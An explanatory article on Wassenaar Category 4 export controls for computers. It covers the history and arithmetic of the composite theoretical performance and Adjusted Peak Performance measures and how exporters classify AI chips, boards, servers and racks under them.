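# Wassenaar Category 4 controls on computers, and how to apply their performance thresholds to AI hardware

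## What Wassenaar controls and how its computer category is organised

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses) should need an export licence. The states adopted its founding document, the Initial Elements, in July 1996, and they normally meet in Vienna. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists members including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the Republic of Korea, India, the Russian Federation and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Taiwan are not members.

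The states decide by consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. One objection is therefore enough to keep an item off the list. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a Russian veto has led a growing number of states and the EU to adopt some controls on their own.

The Arrangement publishes a munitions list and a dual-use list. The dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, and Category 4 covers computers. Category 4 takes up six pages in the December 2022 edition, two of which explain how to calculate a single number.

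That number has changed, which can confuse people who start with older material. Until the mid-2000s the list rated computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The states agreed in December 2005 to replace it with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) carried the change into American rules. The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods. APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips mostly multiply tables of much shorter numbers, and governments that want to control that kind of computing use other entries, which they adopted without full Wassenaar agreement.

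### From a list in Vienna to a duty on an exporter

Each participating state puts the Wassenaar list into its own law, and companies are bound by that law rather than by the list itself. The date the list takes effect may vary from state to state, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. An exporter in Finland has to obey Annex I to the EU's dual-use regulation. The version in the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". An exporter in England has to obey the Export Control Order 2008 and a dual-use regulation that Britain kept from its time in the EU. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) is a convenient consolidated text, but it opens with a caution that it has no force in law.

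Changes to the Wassenaar list take close to a year to become law in Europe. The EU changes in the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) were based on the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 but took effect only in mid-November 2025. The Arrangement published its next list on 5 December 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). The matching EU regulation, number 2026/2288, entered into force on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software vendor AEB. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a repost of the British government's notice, gives 1 December 2026 as the planned date for Great Britain. So for most of 2026, the Wassenaar website showed the new list while European exporters had to follow the previous one.

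The December 2025 list, WA-LIST (25) 1 Corr., was still current in late November 2026, with the next plenary due in December. The chair's statement on the 2025 plenary lists changes to entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, and does not mention computers. This suggests that Category 4 changed little that year, but the statement gives only highlights, so anyone with a borderline machine should check the limit in the law that applies to them.

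If an item matches a control entry, the exporter needs a licence. The item can still be exported, and for many destinations the licence is close to a formality. The EU has a standing authorisation, EU001, for exports to a group of friendly countries. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*, a law firm's briefing, lists Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States. For other destinations, an official may look at the buyer and the intended use before deciding whether to grant a licence.

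The same chip can therefore carry different obligations depending on where it goes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), a US rule, requires a licence to send advanced semiconductors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but waives the requirement, subject to reporting, for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Classification comes first and only identifies the item, while the obligations also depend on the destination and the company involved.

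An unlisted item may still be restricted for some destinations. The British consolidated list, for instance, leaves out country-specific sanctions, which exporters have to check separately.

### Category 4, entry by entry

Each entry in the list has a category number, a letter for the type of item and a serial number. A stands for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Wassenaar's 4.A.3 becomes 4A003 in the EU and US lists. In the EU list, the first of the three digits shows where the entry came from, with 0 for Wassenaar and 5 for items that EU states accepted although the multilateral regimes had not. The British consolidated list marks origin with a letter instead, using [W] for Wassenaar.

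| Entry | What it covers | What decides whether an item falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.1 | Computers for extreme conditions | Temperature range or resistance to radiation |
| 4.A.3 | Digital computers, electronic assemblies and related equipment | Mainly APP |
| 4.A.4 | Systolic array, neural and optical computers | Type of design, with no speed limit |
| 4.A.5 | Systems for creating, controlling or delivering intrusion software | Purpose |
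| 4.B, 4.C | Nothing at present | |
| 4.D | Software | Purpose, or the APP of the machine it helps to make |
| 4.E | Technology, meaning know-how such as designs and manuals | The same |

Entry 4.A.1 covers computers of any speed that are rated to work below −45 °C or above 85 °C, or that are hardened against radiation beyond set doses. It has exceptions for civil uses such as cars, trains and aircraft. The entry can therefore cover a slow processor for a satellite, but it almost never covers a server in an air-conditioned hall.

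Category 4 controls AI hardware mainly through item 4.A.3. This item covers digital computers whose adjusted peak performance (APP) exceeds a limit expressed in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), which are trillions of 64-bit operations per second, adjusted for processor type. It also covers electronic assemblies, such as boards, designed to join processors so that their combined APP exceeds the limit. The limit is 70 WT in the list published by the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, which uses the same numbering and wording as Wassenaar's although Hong Kong is not a participating state.

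Entry 4.A.4 is easy to misread because its terms seem to describe AI hardware. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), a neural computer is a device that mimics neurons and is distinguished by its "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among its components, based on previous data. An ordinary GPU runs a neural network as a program. The weights are numbers in its memory, and training changes them but not the wiring. On a plain reading, then, a GPU is not a neural computer, even if it runs only neural networks. Engineers also use "systolic array" for the grid of multipliers inside Google's TPU and similar chips, but the list's definition covers only computers in which the user can control the flow of data down to individual logic gates.

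In the December 2022 text, entries 4.D.1 and 4.E.1 cover software and technology for developing or producing computers above 24 WT, while the hardware limit is 70 WT. A company can therefore export a computer between those limits without a Category 4 licence but needs one to export the design files. This is presumably because a design lets the recipient make any number of machines and perhaps improve on them.

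Two general notes at the front of the list narrow the controls on software and technology considerably. They exempt software and technology in the public domain, software that shops sell from stock without restriction for customers to install themselves, and technology that belongs to basic scientific research. A freely downloadable compiler for AI chips is therefore outside Category 4, whatever machine it runs on. However, technology required for a controlled computer stays controlled even when someone applies it to an uncontrolled one. The British list defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, so the design work that makes a server exceptionally fast may need a licence, but the drawing of its case does not.

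### Why chips are in Category 3

Category 4 covers computers, but an AI chip on its own belongs in Category 3, which covers electronics. This is because a chip is normally only a part of a digital computer, which Wassenaar defines as equipment that can accept data, store data or instructions, process data using a stored sequence of instructions that can be modified, and provide output. The chip could also end up in a radar or a telephone exchange, and its maker may not know its end use when selling it, so it makes sense to list it with other components rather than with finished computers.

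The boundary has exceptions. A note to 4A003 expressly includes array processors, digital signal processors and logic processors, and computers that are essential to telecommunications equipment can fall under Category 5 instead. The basic division still holds across national lists, and the newer AI controls follow it. The United States controls advanced chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The corresponding EU entries are 3A501 and 4A507.

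These entries bring matrix arithmetic under control. Most use total processing performance (TPP), which counts operations on short numbers as well as long ones. They are still spreading. The EU's 2026 update added some advanced computing chips and assemblies. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combines the regimes' decisions with additional commitments that EU states accepted within Wassenaar. The EU's 2025 list already contained items on which the regimes could not agree unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Britain's 2026 amendments also cover advanced computing alongside the Wassenaar changes. An exporter who checks only the Wassenaar text could therefore classify an AI chip correctly under it and still break the law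 at home.

### Numbers instead of names

Category 4 does not list any brands or model numbers. The American chip controls work the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the controlled chips as those "exceeding specified performance thresholds".

A list of product names would be simpler to apply than a formula, but it would mostly cover the previous year's products. Exporters could look up a product without having to work out what counts as an operation. However, all 42 states would have to agree to each new name at a plenary that meets once a year, and the EU and Britain then need most of another year to change their law. Chip makers release new products about once a year. A maker could also avoid the control for a while by renaming a chip.

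The list does use names for things whose identity doesn't change. For example, it identifies many chemicals by name and registry number. Because one substance can have several numbers, an opening note extends control to any chemical with the same structural formula, whatever its name or number. A chemical's formula determines what it is. The closest equivalent for a chip is its specification, which is roughly what a performance limit describes.

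A description by performance covers products nobody has announced yet, including those from companies that did not exist when the states agreed the text. However, someone has to calculate the performance, and someone else has to be able to check it. In the United States, applicants for a licence to export a Category 4 computer must write its APP on the form, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. A limit also gives designers a figure to stay under. As ordinary computers get faster, a fixed limit covers more and more goods that no one meant to control, so it needs upkeep. In Hong Kong's entry, the single line with the APP limit refers to six legal notices, from 2006 to 2023.

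Performance descriptions can also be vague when they refer to each other. For a time the American rules covered any other item on the control list that met or exceeded the parameters of 3A090 or 4A090, so exporters of quite different equipment had to work out whether the rules applied to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the performance test but replaced the phrase with specific paragraphs in nine named entries, so exporters knew where to look for it.

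### The hardware, from arithmetic unit to cluster

The smallest relevant part is the arithmetic unit, a circuit that adds or multiplies numbers. An accelerator, such as a GPU or TPU, is a chip with thousands of these units working in parallel. A general-purpose processor has far fewer and uses more of its area for controlling which operations run next.

A manufacturer mounts the accelerator on a board with power circuits and connectors, and the control lists count such a board as an electronic assembly. Several boards, often eight, go into a server with general-purpose processors, memory and network connections. A server can do useful work once plugged in. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and in some recent designs its internal wiring is fast enough for dozens of accelerators to work on one problem almost like a single machine. A cluster is many racks on a network, and the largest AI training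 clusters have hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

The arithmetic units are the same at each of these levels, but the number an exporter has to count, and the entry they are counted under, change from level to level.

### What the machines calculate

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. Take one with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and multiply it by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each number in the result comes from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second:

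- top left: 1×5 + 2×7 = 19
- top right: 1×6 + 2×8 = 22
- bottom left: 3×5 + 4×7 = 43
- bottom right: 3×6 + 4×8 = 50

A chip computes the 19 by keeping a running total that starts at 0. It multiplies 1 by 5 and adds the product, which gives 5, then multiplies 2 by 7 and adds that product, which gives 19. Each step, one multiplication and one addition to the total, is a multiply-accumulate operation. The whole result has four numbers with two steps each, so it takes eight multiply-accumulates. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n × n × n multiply-accumulates, so doubling n means eight times the work.

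Eight multiply-accumulates can count as eight operations or sixteen, depending on the convention. Manufacturers normally count the multiplication and the addition separately, which gives sixteen. Under the Wassenaar note on APP, an addition and a multiplication that a processor performs together in one cycle also count as two operations. Someone who reads a data sheet's multiply-accumulate figure as a count of operations will therefore understate the chip's performance by half.

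Bit length is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. With 64 bits in the usual format, a computer stores one third correctly to about 16 decimal digits, while with 16 bits it stores 0.33325. A weather simulation often needs the longer format because it repeats its calculations so many times that small errors can add up. Neural networks tolerate lower precision well, and many now run on 8 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so a designer can fit many more circuits on the same chip.

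The two kinds of control differ on this point. Suppose an accelerator can do 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 50 trillion on 64-bit numbers. Only the 50 trillion count towards its APP. If the designer removes the 64-bit circuits, the chip's rate is zero under the note on APP, even though it is just as good at AI as before.

Data sheets often give two speeds for the same bit length, one dense and one sparse. Many of the numbers in a trained network are zero or close enough to be set to zero, and multiplying by zero adds nothing to the total. For the row (3, 0, 0, 5), a dense calculation takes four multiply-accumulates, while a chip that can skip the zeros needs two. Some accelerators do this when at least two of every four numbers are zero, and their makers advertise a sparse rate of twice the dense one. That rate counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed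 them, and it applies only to matrices that fit the pattern. TPP uses the dense rate, which is the lower of the two.

Both rates are peak rates: they give the chip's speed when every unit is busy in every cycle. An accelerator with 100,000 multiply-accumulate units, each doing two operations per cycle, and 1.5 billion cycles per second has a peak of 100,000 × 2 × 1.5 billion, or 300 trillion operations per second. Real programs run well below the peak because the units sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips. Large training runs commonly achieve about a third to a half of the peak.

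Achieved speed is a poor basis for a control, even though it is closer to what a military planner would care about. It depends on the program as much as on the machine, and an exporter who wanted a low figure could pick a program that runs badly. The APP note therefore requires the theoretical maximum speed for each processor. If it is unclear whether parts of a machine can work at the same time, but the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure that they can, the calculation must assume that they do.

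## How composite theoretical performance worked and why it was dropped

Composite theoretical performance (CTP), like APP, rated a computer by its theoretical maximum speed, given as a single number in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Unlike APP, it also counted arithmetic on short numbers. Several of the notes on APP come from CTP. American officials used CTP to classify computer exports from August 1991 to April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

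### The formula

The calculation starts from the computing element. An early EU control list, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 22 October 1996 amending Decision 94/942/CFSP* (1996), defined it as the "smallest computational unit that produces an arithmetic or logic result". One chip can contain several computing elements. The three-step method is the same in the December 1998 Wassenaar list and in *Category 4*, a copy of the American entries from about 2001.

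The first step is to calculate an element's effective calculating rate, R. If t is the time in microseconds that the element needs for one operation, R is in millions of operations per second.

- For floating-point numbers, which a computer stores with an exponent as in scientific notation, R is the larger of 1/t(add) and 1/t(multiply).
- For fixed-point numbers, which are mostly whole numbers, R = 1/(3 × t(add)). An element that can multiply but not add gets 1/t(multiply).
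- For simple logic circuits that do no arithmetic, R = 1/(3 × t(log)), where t(log) is the time for one basic logic operation.
- For special logic circuits outside all these cases, R = R′ × WL/64, where R′ is the number of results per second and WL is the number of bits in each operand.

If an element performs several identical operations in one clock cycle, t is the cycle time divided by the number of operations. An element that performs an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counts as two elements.

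**Step 2 adjusts for word length, the older term for bit length.** An element's theoretical performance, TP, is R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96 and WL is the word length in bits. L is 1 for 64 bits, 2/3 for 32 bits and 1/2 for 16 bits. This step does not apply to the special logic circuits. If an element handles several word lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TP.

L falls more slowly than the bit length. A circuit that does one 64-bit operation per cycle can often be built to do four 16-bit operations instead. This quadruples its R and halves its L, so its TP doubles.

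**Step 3: combining the elements.** The exporter ranks the n elements from fastest to slowest and calculates

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C is a coefficient for how closely the element works with the others. If the elements share memory, every C is 0.75. (Some very slow machines, below 194 Mtops, could use a smaller coefficient.) If the elements have separate memories and exchange data over channels, C depends on the element's place in the ranking:

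| Place in the ranking, i | Coefficient Cᵢ |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × kᵢ |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × kᵢ |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × kᵢ |
| Above 256 | 0.30 × kᵢ |

Here kᵢ = Sᵢ/Kr, up to a maximum of 1. Sᵢ is the combined maximum data rate of the channels attached to element i, in megabytes per second, and Kr is a constant of 20 megabytes per second. A slow connection therefore lowers the rating. The exporter leaves k out for elements 2 to 12 if their TP is above 50 Mtops. The coefficients presumably fall because each additional processor tends to contribute less than the one before.

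### One processor, then a hundred

A hypothetical processor running at 500 million cycles per second completes each cycle in 0.002 microseconds. Its single computing element can do one 64-bit floating-point addition or multiplication, or one 32-bit whole-number addition, per cycle.

- Floating point: R = 1/0.002 = 500, L = 1, TP = 500
- Whole numbers: R = 1/(3 × 0.002) = 166.7, L = 2/3, TP = 111.1

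The higher value counts, so the CTP is 500 Mtops. Four of these processors sharing one memory have a CTP of 500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500, or 1,625 Mtops.

If a machine has a hundred of these processors, each with its own memory, and special hardware that gives every processor at least 20 megabytes per second, all the k factors are 1.

- Processor 1: 500
- Processors 2 to 32: 31 × 0.75 × 500 = 11,625
- Processors 33 to 64: 32 × 0.60 × 500 = 9,600
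- Processors 65 to 100: 36 × 0.45 × 500 = 8,100

The CTP is 29,825 Mtops. With channels of 10 megabytes per second, k is 0.5 from processor 13 onwards and the CTP falls to 17,225 Mtops.

If the same hundred processors sit in ordinary computers on an office network, the CTP is 500, because a note to the formula forbids adding up elements connected by a local area network or by software. The hardware can do the same number of operations per second in all these cases, but the rating varies by a factor of 60.

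### How a desktop computer came to exceed the limit

The limits rose quickly. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported an increase in the general American limit from 12.5 to 194 Mtops and a new definition of "supercomputer" starting at 2,000 Mtops. From 1996 the American rules sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India, Israel and about 50 others were in tier 3, where the limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. The later American figures come from the rules themselves and from *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

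| Date | Limit in Mtops | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 194 | Most American exports |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | American exports to tier 3 |
| December 1998 | 2,000 | Wassenaar entry 4.A.3 |
| August 1999 | 2,000 military, 12,300 civilian | American exports to tier 3 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | American exports to tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | American exports to tier 3 |
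| March 2002 | 28,000 | American entry 4A003 |

Personal computers were catching up with these limits by 1999. That July, White House chief of staff John Podesta told reporters that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would pass 2,000 Mtops by the autumn, according to a transcript from the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security).

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450 MHz model a rating of 2,775 Mtops, which matches the formula. The chip had a unit for images and sound that could do four 32-bit additions and four 32-bit multiplications per cycle. The additions count as one element and the multiplications as another, each with a TP of 450 × 4 × 2/3 = 1,200. A separate unit could do one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per cycle, which adds two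 more elements, each with a TP of 450. The CTP is therefore 1,200 + 0.75 × (1,200 + 450 + 450) = 2,775.

With the 64-bit unit alone, the G4 would have had a CTP of about 788 Mtops, well under the limit. The multimedia unit pushed it over the limit, which legally made it a high-performance computer.

Steve Jobs announced at the G4's launch that the government classed it as a supercomputer and that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide", as quoted in Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. An advertisement showed tanks surrounding the machine. This marketing was a poor account of the rules. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which took effect four weeks before the launch, a military buyer in a tier 3 country needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 Mtops. Apple could sell to most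 civilian buyers there after notifying the government, unless an agency objected within ten days.

The same rule had already scheduled both the military limit and the notification level to rise to 6,500 on 23 January 2000. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported in October that Apple's marketing director did not expect a quick remedy, but the G4's problem lasted less than five months.

Sony's PlayStation 2 is a less certain case. Japan's trade ministry put the console under export control in March 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reported that exporters needed a permit for more than $472 worth of such goods. The console sold for $376, so exporting more than one required a permit. According to Widescreen Review, Sony confirmed the controls, but company officials described them as little more than extra paperwork.

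None of these accounts gives an Mtops figure. Sony advertised 6.2 billion floating-point operations per second for the console's processor, almost all of them on 32-bit numbers. That would put its CTP between about 3,100 and 4,100 Mtops, above the limit in the 1998 Wassenaar list. But the press gave other reasons for the controls. Quang Hong reported on a games industry site that the ministry acted first because of the console's encryption and then, in April, because its parts could be used in weapons. Japanese newspapers cited its fast image processing. The 1998 list had a separate limit for graphics chips, which may have been the reason for the controls. The ministry later reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and simplified the procedure.

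### From 6,500 to 28,000 Mtops

In December 2000 the Wassenaar states agreed to raise the limit in their list. The United States followed on 5 March 2002 with a rule in the Federal Register (2002) raising the limit in entry 4A003 from 6,500 to 28,000 Mtops. It justified the change by citing rapid technological progress and "controllability", meaning whether governments could still keep such machines from buyers.

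By then a licence exception let exporters send computers of up to 85,000 Mtops to many tier 3 buyers, but it came with conditions, such as a ban on reselling the machine abroad without permission. Taking a computer off the list removed these conditions as well as the licence requirement.

The White House had used the same limit of 28,000 Mtops for tier 3 in August 2000. GAO traced it to manufacturers' sales forecasts, which predicted that computers with eight processors and about 26,000 Mtops would be widely available by early 2001. Officials set the limit slightly above that. CCRE, an industry coalition, welcomed the change but called it a short-term fix that new chips would soon make obsolete.

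### What the critics objected to

One complaint was that Mtops predicted real performance badly. In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, manufacturers and academics, who found that the performance of delivered systems differed from the calculated figure by a factor of 2 because designs varied so much. A machine just under the limit could therefore easily outperform one just above it. According to GAO, the rating depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out factors such as memory access time. GAO relied on studies and interviews and did not test any machines itself, but the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the computer industry all agreed that the measure was out of date.

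It was also unclear what a given number of Mtops would let a foreign military do. In 1998 Seymour Goodman of Stanford University and two colleagues published a study that linked military programs to the computers that ran them. GAO counted 172 applications in it that ran on machines of up to 28,000 Mtops, 47 of them on machines above 20,000. Goodman and his colleagues warned against using the study this way to choose a limit. A laboratory may have run a program on a faster computer than it needed, and another computer with the same rating might not be able to run it. They also wanted to know which countries could make productive use of such machines, but the US government could tell them very little.

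Clustering was a more serious problem. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 Mtops from parts that anyone could buy, two and a half times the tier 3 limit that the White House announced the following year. In an evening on the web, a reporter found a Bangkok university's guide to building a parallel computer from cheap PCs (Los Angeles Times, 1999). GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because a buyer could legally import many small computers and link them after delivery.

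Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. That was a real obstacle in 2000, but better software could remove it.

Clustering also wasn't really a fault in the formula, because even if the rules had required exporters to add up all the computers on a network, a shop selling PCs one at a time would still have had nothing to report. GAO accepted that none of the three replacement measures the Commerce Department was studying would solve the clustering problem.

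Goodman had argued since 1995 that many computers were too common to control. "We used to be able to control these things pretty effectively," he told the Los Angeles Times, because there had been only a few hundred machines, whereas companies were now making powerful chips by the tens of millions. Scott McNealy, the head of Sun Microsystems, compared controlling them to taking away air. McNealy had a commercial interest in the matter, but government scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory held a similar view of clusters. Even Christopher Cox, whose congressional committee had attacked Goodman's 1995 study and wanted strict limits, conceded in June 1999 that computers at or slightly above the American limit were too widespread to control.

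William Reinsch, the official in charge of the controls, made a more modest argument that they slowed other countries down and left gaps in what those countries could get. This seems right for large machines from a few manufacturers, but it does little to justify a limit that a desktop computer can exceed.

### The case for a calculated figure

Many of the critics wanted a better number, but it was hard to find one that officials could use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, such a rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each computer. A calculation from the design can meet these conditions, since two exporters with the same machine should get the same answer and an official can check it without switching the machine on.

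Each alternative that GAO described had problems. Counting processors would have required a definition of a processor, and the industry had not agreed on one. Measuring a computer's power use relative to its size would have given different results for the same electronics in cases of different sizes. A test program such as Linpack, which solves large systems of equations, comes closer to measuring useful work, but the result changes with the operating system, and the exporter may not know which one the buyer will install. Some manufacturers also said that designers would find ways around any particular test.

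Tests don't remove the factor-of-2 error either, because their results partly depend on the programmers' skill. According to the guide, better compilers (the programs that translate code for the processor) and careful tuning can sometimes double an application's speed.

By the early 2000s, however, CTP no longer met these conditions well. Processors had become so complex that some calculations required confidential design details, and even with those details, experts had difficulty agreeing on the correct value. This disagreement made CTP much less attractive, even though it could be calculated without testing.

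### Why the states changed the measure in 2005

After a review in 2004, the United States and Japan proposed APP, and the Wassenaar states accepted it unanimously in December 2005. A committee of American industry and government experts had developed the formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the reasons in its April 2006 rule.

CTP was dropped mainly because it ranked computers in the wrong order. At the time, the Defense and Energy departments were most concerned about vector supercomputers, specialised systems with instructions that work on long rows of numbers at once. These ran many scientific programs much closer to their peak speed than systems built from ordinary processors did. CTP did not adjust for this, so a large collection of cheap chips could have the same rating as a vector machine that was far more useful for weapons research. APP gives vector processors three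 times the weight of other processors.

The Bureau also objected to counting operations on short numbers. By 2006 even cheap processors had multimedia units like the one in the G4. Including their operations complicated the calculation and, by the Bureau's estimate, overstated a system's capacity for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. APP leaves these operations out. Officials had also considered formulas that included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors, but these would have required even more confidential data than CTP did.

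The Bureau set the new limit at 0.75 WT to keep controls on expensive, specially built machines and release the rest. It took into account that Chinese organisations had already built clusters fast enough for the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. The change did not close the clustering gap, because APP also leaves out connections over ordinary networks.

Mtops can't be converted into WT at a fixed rate, because the two measures count different operations. To convert some US-only limits, the Bureau looked for a chip with a CTP close to the old limit, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. For the lowest limit, 6 Mtops, it used the Intel 386, a 1980s processor, and arrived at 0.00001 WT.

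Leaving out short numbers was a sensible correction for the scientific computing of 2005, but it has a very different effect on AI hardware. For the accelerator in the earlier example, CTP's word-length adjustment would have counted the 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second at half their rate, or 500 trillion, before any reduction for combining elements, while APP leaves those operations out and starts from 50 trillion.

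## Deciding what the item is: chip, board, server, rack or cluster

Each of these measures is calculated for a specific set of processors, so an exporter has to decide what the item is first. An installation with several hundred accelerators can be several hundred items or only a few, depending on how much of it the exporter assembles before export.

### What crosses the border

The exporter starts by listing what will cross the border, in the condition in which it will travel. A contract for "one AI cluster" may cover crates of servers, network switches, cables and spare boards, plus management software that the customer downloads. The software and manuals have their own entries. Used equipment counts the same as new, according to a general note in the UK government's consolidated list.

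The exporter next matches each item to an entry. A complete computer usually belongs under 4A003.b, a board under 4A003.c, equipment that links computers under 4A003.g, and a loose chip in Category 3. If several entries could fit, the exporter has to check them all. For example, a server with encryption functions must also be checked against the information security entries in Category 5, even if a small component does the encrypting. According to CustomsMobile, an American licence application that includes items from both categories is filed under Category 5.

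Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 770*, a set of interpretations of the American list, the normal parts of an assembled machine are covered by the machine's licence or exemption. Spares and parts for resale need their own classification. The Bureau also warns against building a part into a machine to evade a licence requirement.

Under the Bureau's interpretation on ball bearings, if a bearing ships as part of a complete but unassembled machine, the exporter classifies the whole machine. The Bureau wrote this rule only for bearings, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a complete rack of servers shipped unassembled.

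### Computers, boards and the links between them

The definition of a digital computer requires stored instructions that can be modified. Replacing a fixed memory device counts as a modification, but changing the wiring does not. A device with one neural network built permanently into its circuits would therefore fall outside the definition, while any ordinary AI server meets it.

An electronic assembly is a number of components connected to perform a function, "replaceable as an entity and normally capable of being disassembled". An accelerator board fits this description. The list has a separate term, multichip integrated circuit, for two or more chips bonded to a common base, and places these with other chips in Category 3, so a package is not an assembly merely because it contains several pieces of silicon.

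Entry 4A003.c (Wassenaar's 4.A.3.c) covers assemblies "specially designed or modified for enhancing performance by aggregation of processors" if their combined APP exceeds the 70 WT limit. It applies to assemblies that are individually below the limit and shipped separately. Without this rule, an exporter could avoid the control on a large computer by shipping its boards separately. The entry excludes boards specially designed for a product family whose largest configuration stays within the limit.

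The American wording in the December 2012 version of *Category 4* differed slightly, covering assemblies designed "to be capable of" such aggregation. This makes it clearer that the exporter should consider what the boards can form, not only how many are in the shipment. The same document had a lower-tier entry, 4A994, for assemblies designed to work in groups of 16 or more processors, so a board outside 4A003 could still be on the US list, with a licence requirement for fewer destinations.

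Entry 4A003.g covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2.0 gigabytes per second in one direction. Almost any modern AI network exceeds that speed, since a 400-gigabit port carries 50 gigabytes per second. The 2012 American entry had the same link-speed threshold, but its APP limit for computers was only 3 WT and has since risen by a factor of 23.

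The classification of network equipment under 4A003.g depends mostly on the exemptions. These cover internal connections, passive equipment such as cables, and two kinds of controller that connect a computer to a network or communications channel. The definition of a network controller gives token passing and carrier sensing as examples, which are ways for computers to take turns on a shared medium. A modern network card probably still qualifies under one of the two controller definitions. A separate switch is harder to fit into them, so its classification is likely to depend on whether its maker specially designed it to combine computers. There is a good case that 4A003.g doesn't cover an ordinary Ethernet switch that could equally serve an office, though the switch still needs checking against the telecommunications entries. That case is much weaker for a switch that only links accelerators.

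According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the authorisation for a computer system can also cover 4A003.g equipment shipped as part of it. A 4A003.g switch shipped separately needs its own authorisation.

### Computers inside other equipment

A computer may also be part of another product, such as a hospital scanner. Under a note to 4A003, the computer takes the product's control status if the product can't work without it and the computer is not a "principal element" of the product.

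In Category 4, an element is principal if it accounts for more than 35% of the system's value. The exporter compares the price the manufacturer paid for the computer with the normal selling price of the whole system. Suppose a manufacturer buys an AI server for £300,000, spends £400,000 on the other parts of a scanner and sells the scanner for £1 million. The server accounts for 43% of the cost of the parts but only 30% of the selling price, so it is not a principal element.

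Signal processing or image enhancement equipment can exceed 35% and still take the control status of the product it serves, if its maker specially designed it for that product and limited it to the functions the product needs.

A general note at the front of the British list uses the phrase "principal element" for a different test. Exporters must not defeat the controls by sending controlled components inside uncontrolled goods. The goods need a licence if a controlled component is their principal element and someone could realistically take it out or put it to a different use. To judge whether a component is the principal element, the exporter has to weigh quantity, value and technical know-how, with no fixed percentage. Accelerators in a server could easily meet this test because they make up much of its value and a technician can take them out.

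The 35% exception is in a note to 4A003. Britain's newer entry 4A507, which covers computers containing a controlled AI chip, has no such note. An exporter who has used the exception to clear a computer under 4A003 therefore still has to check its chips.

### One installation shipped in five ways

A hypothetical installation has 576 accelerators in eight racks, with nine servers per rack and eight accelerators per server. Special links let each accelerator directly read the memory of the other 71 in its rack, and an ordinary data-centre network connects the racks. A single server is below the 70 WT limit, but a single rack is above it.

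| What the exporter ships | Main entry to check | Accelerators counted together for APP |
|---|---|---|
| 576 loose chips | Category 3 | None, as there is no computer or assembly yet |
| 576 accelerator boards | 4A003.c | 72, the largest group they can form |
| 72 separate servers | 4A003.b, possibly 4A003.c | 8, or 72 under 4A003.c |
| Eight connected racks | 4A003.b | 72 in each rack |
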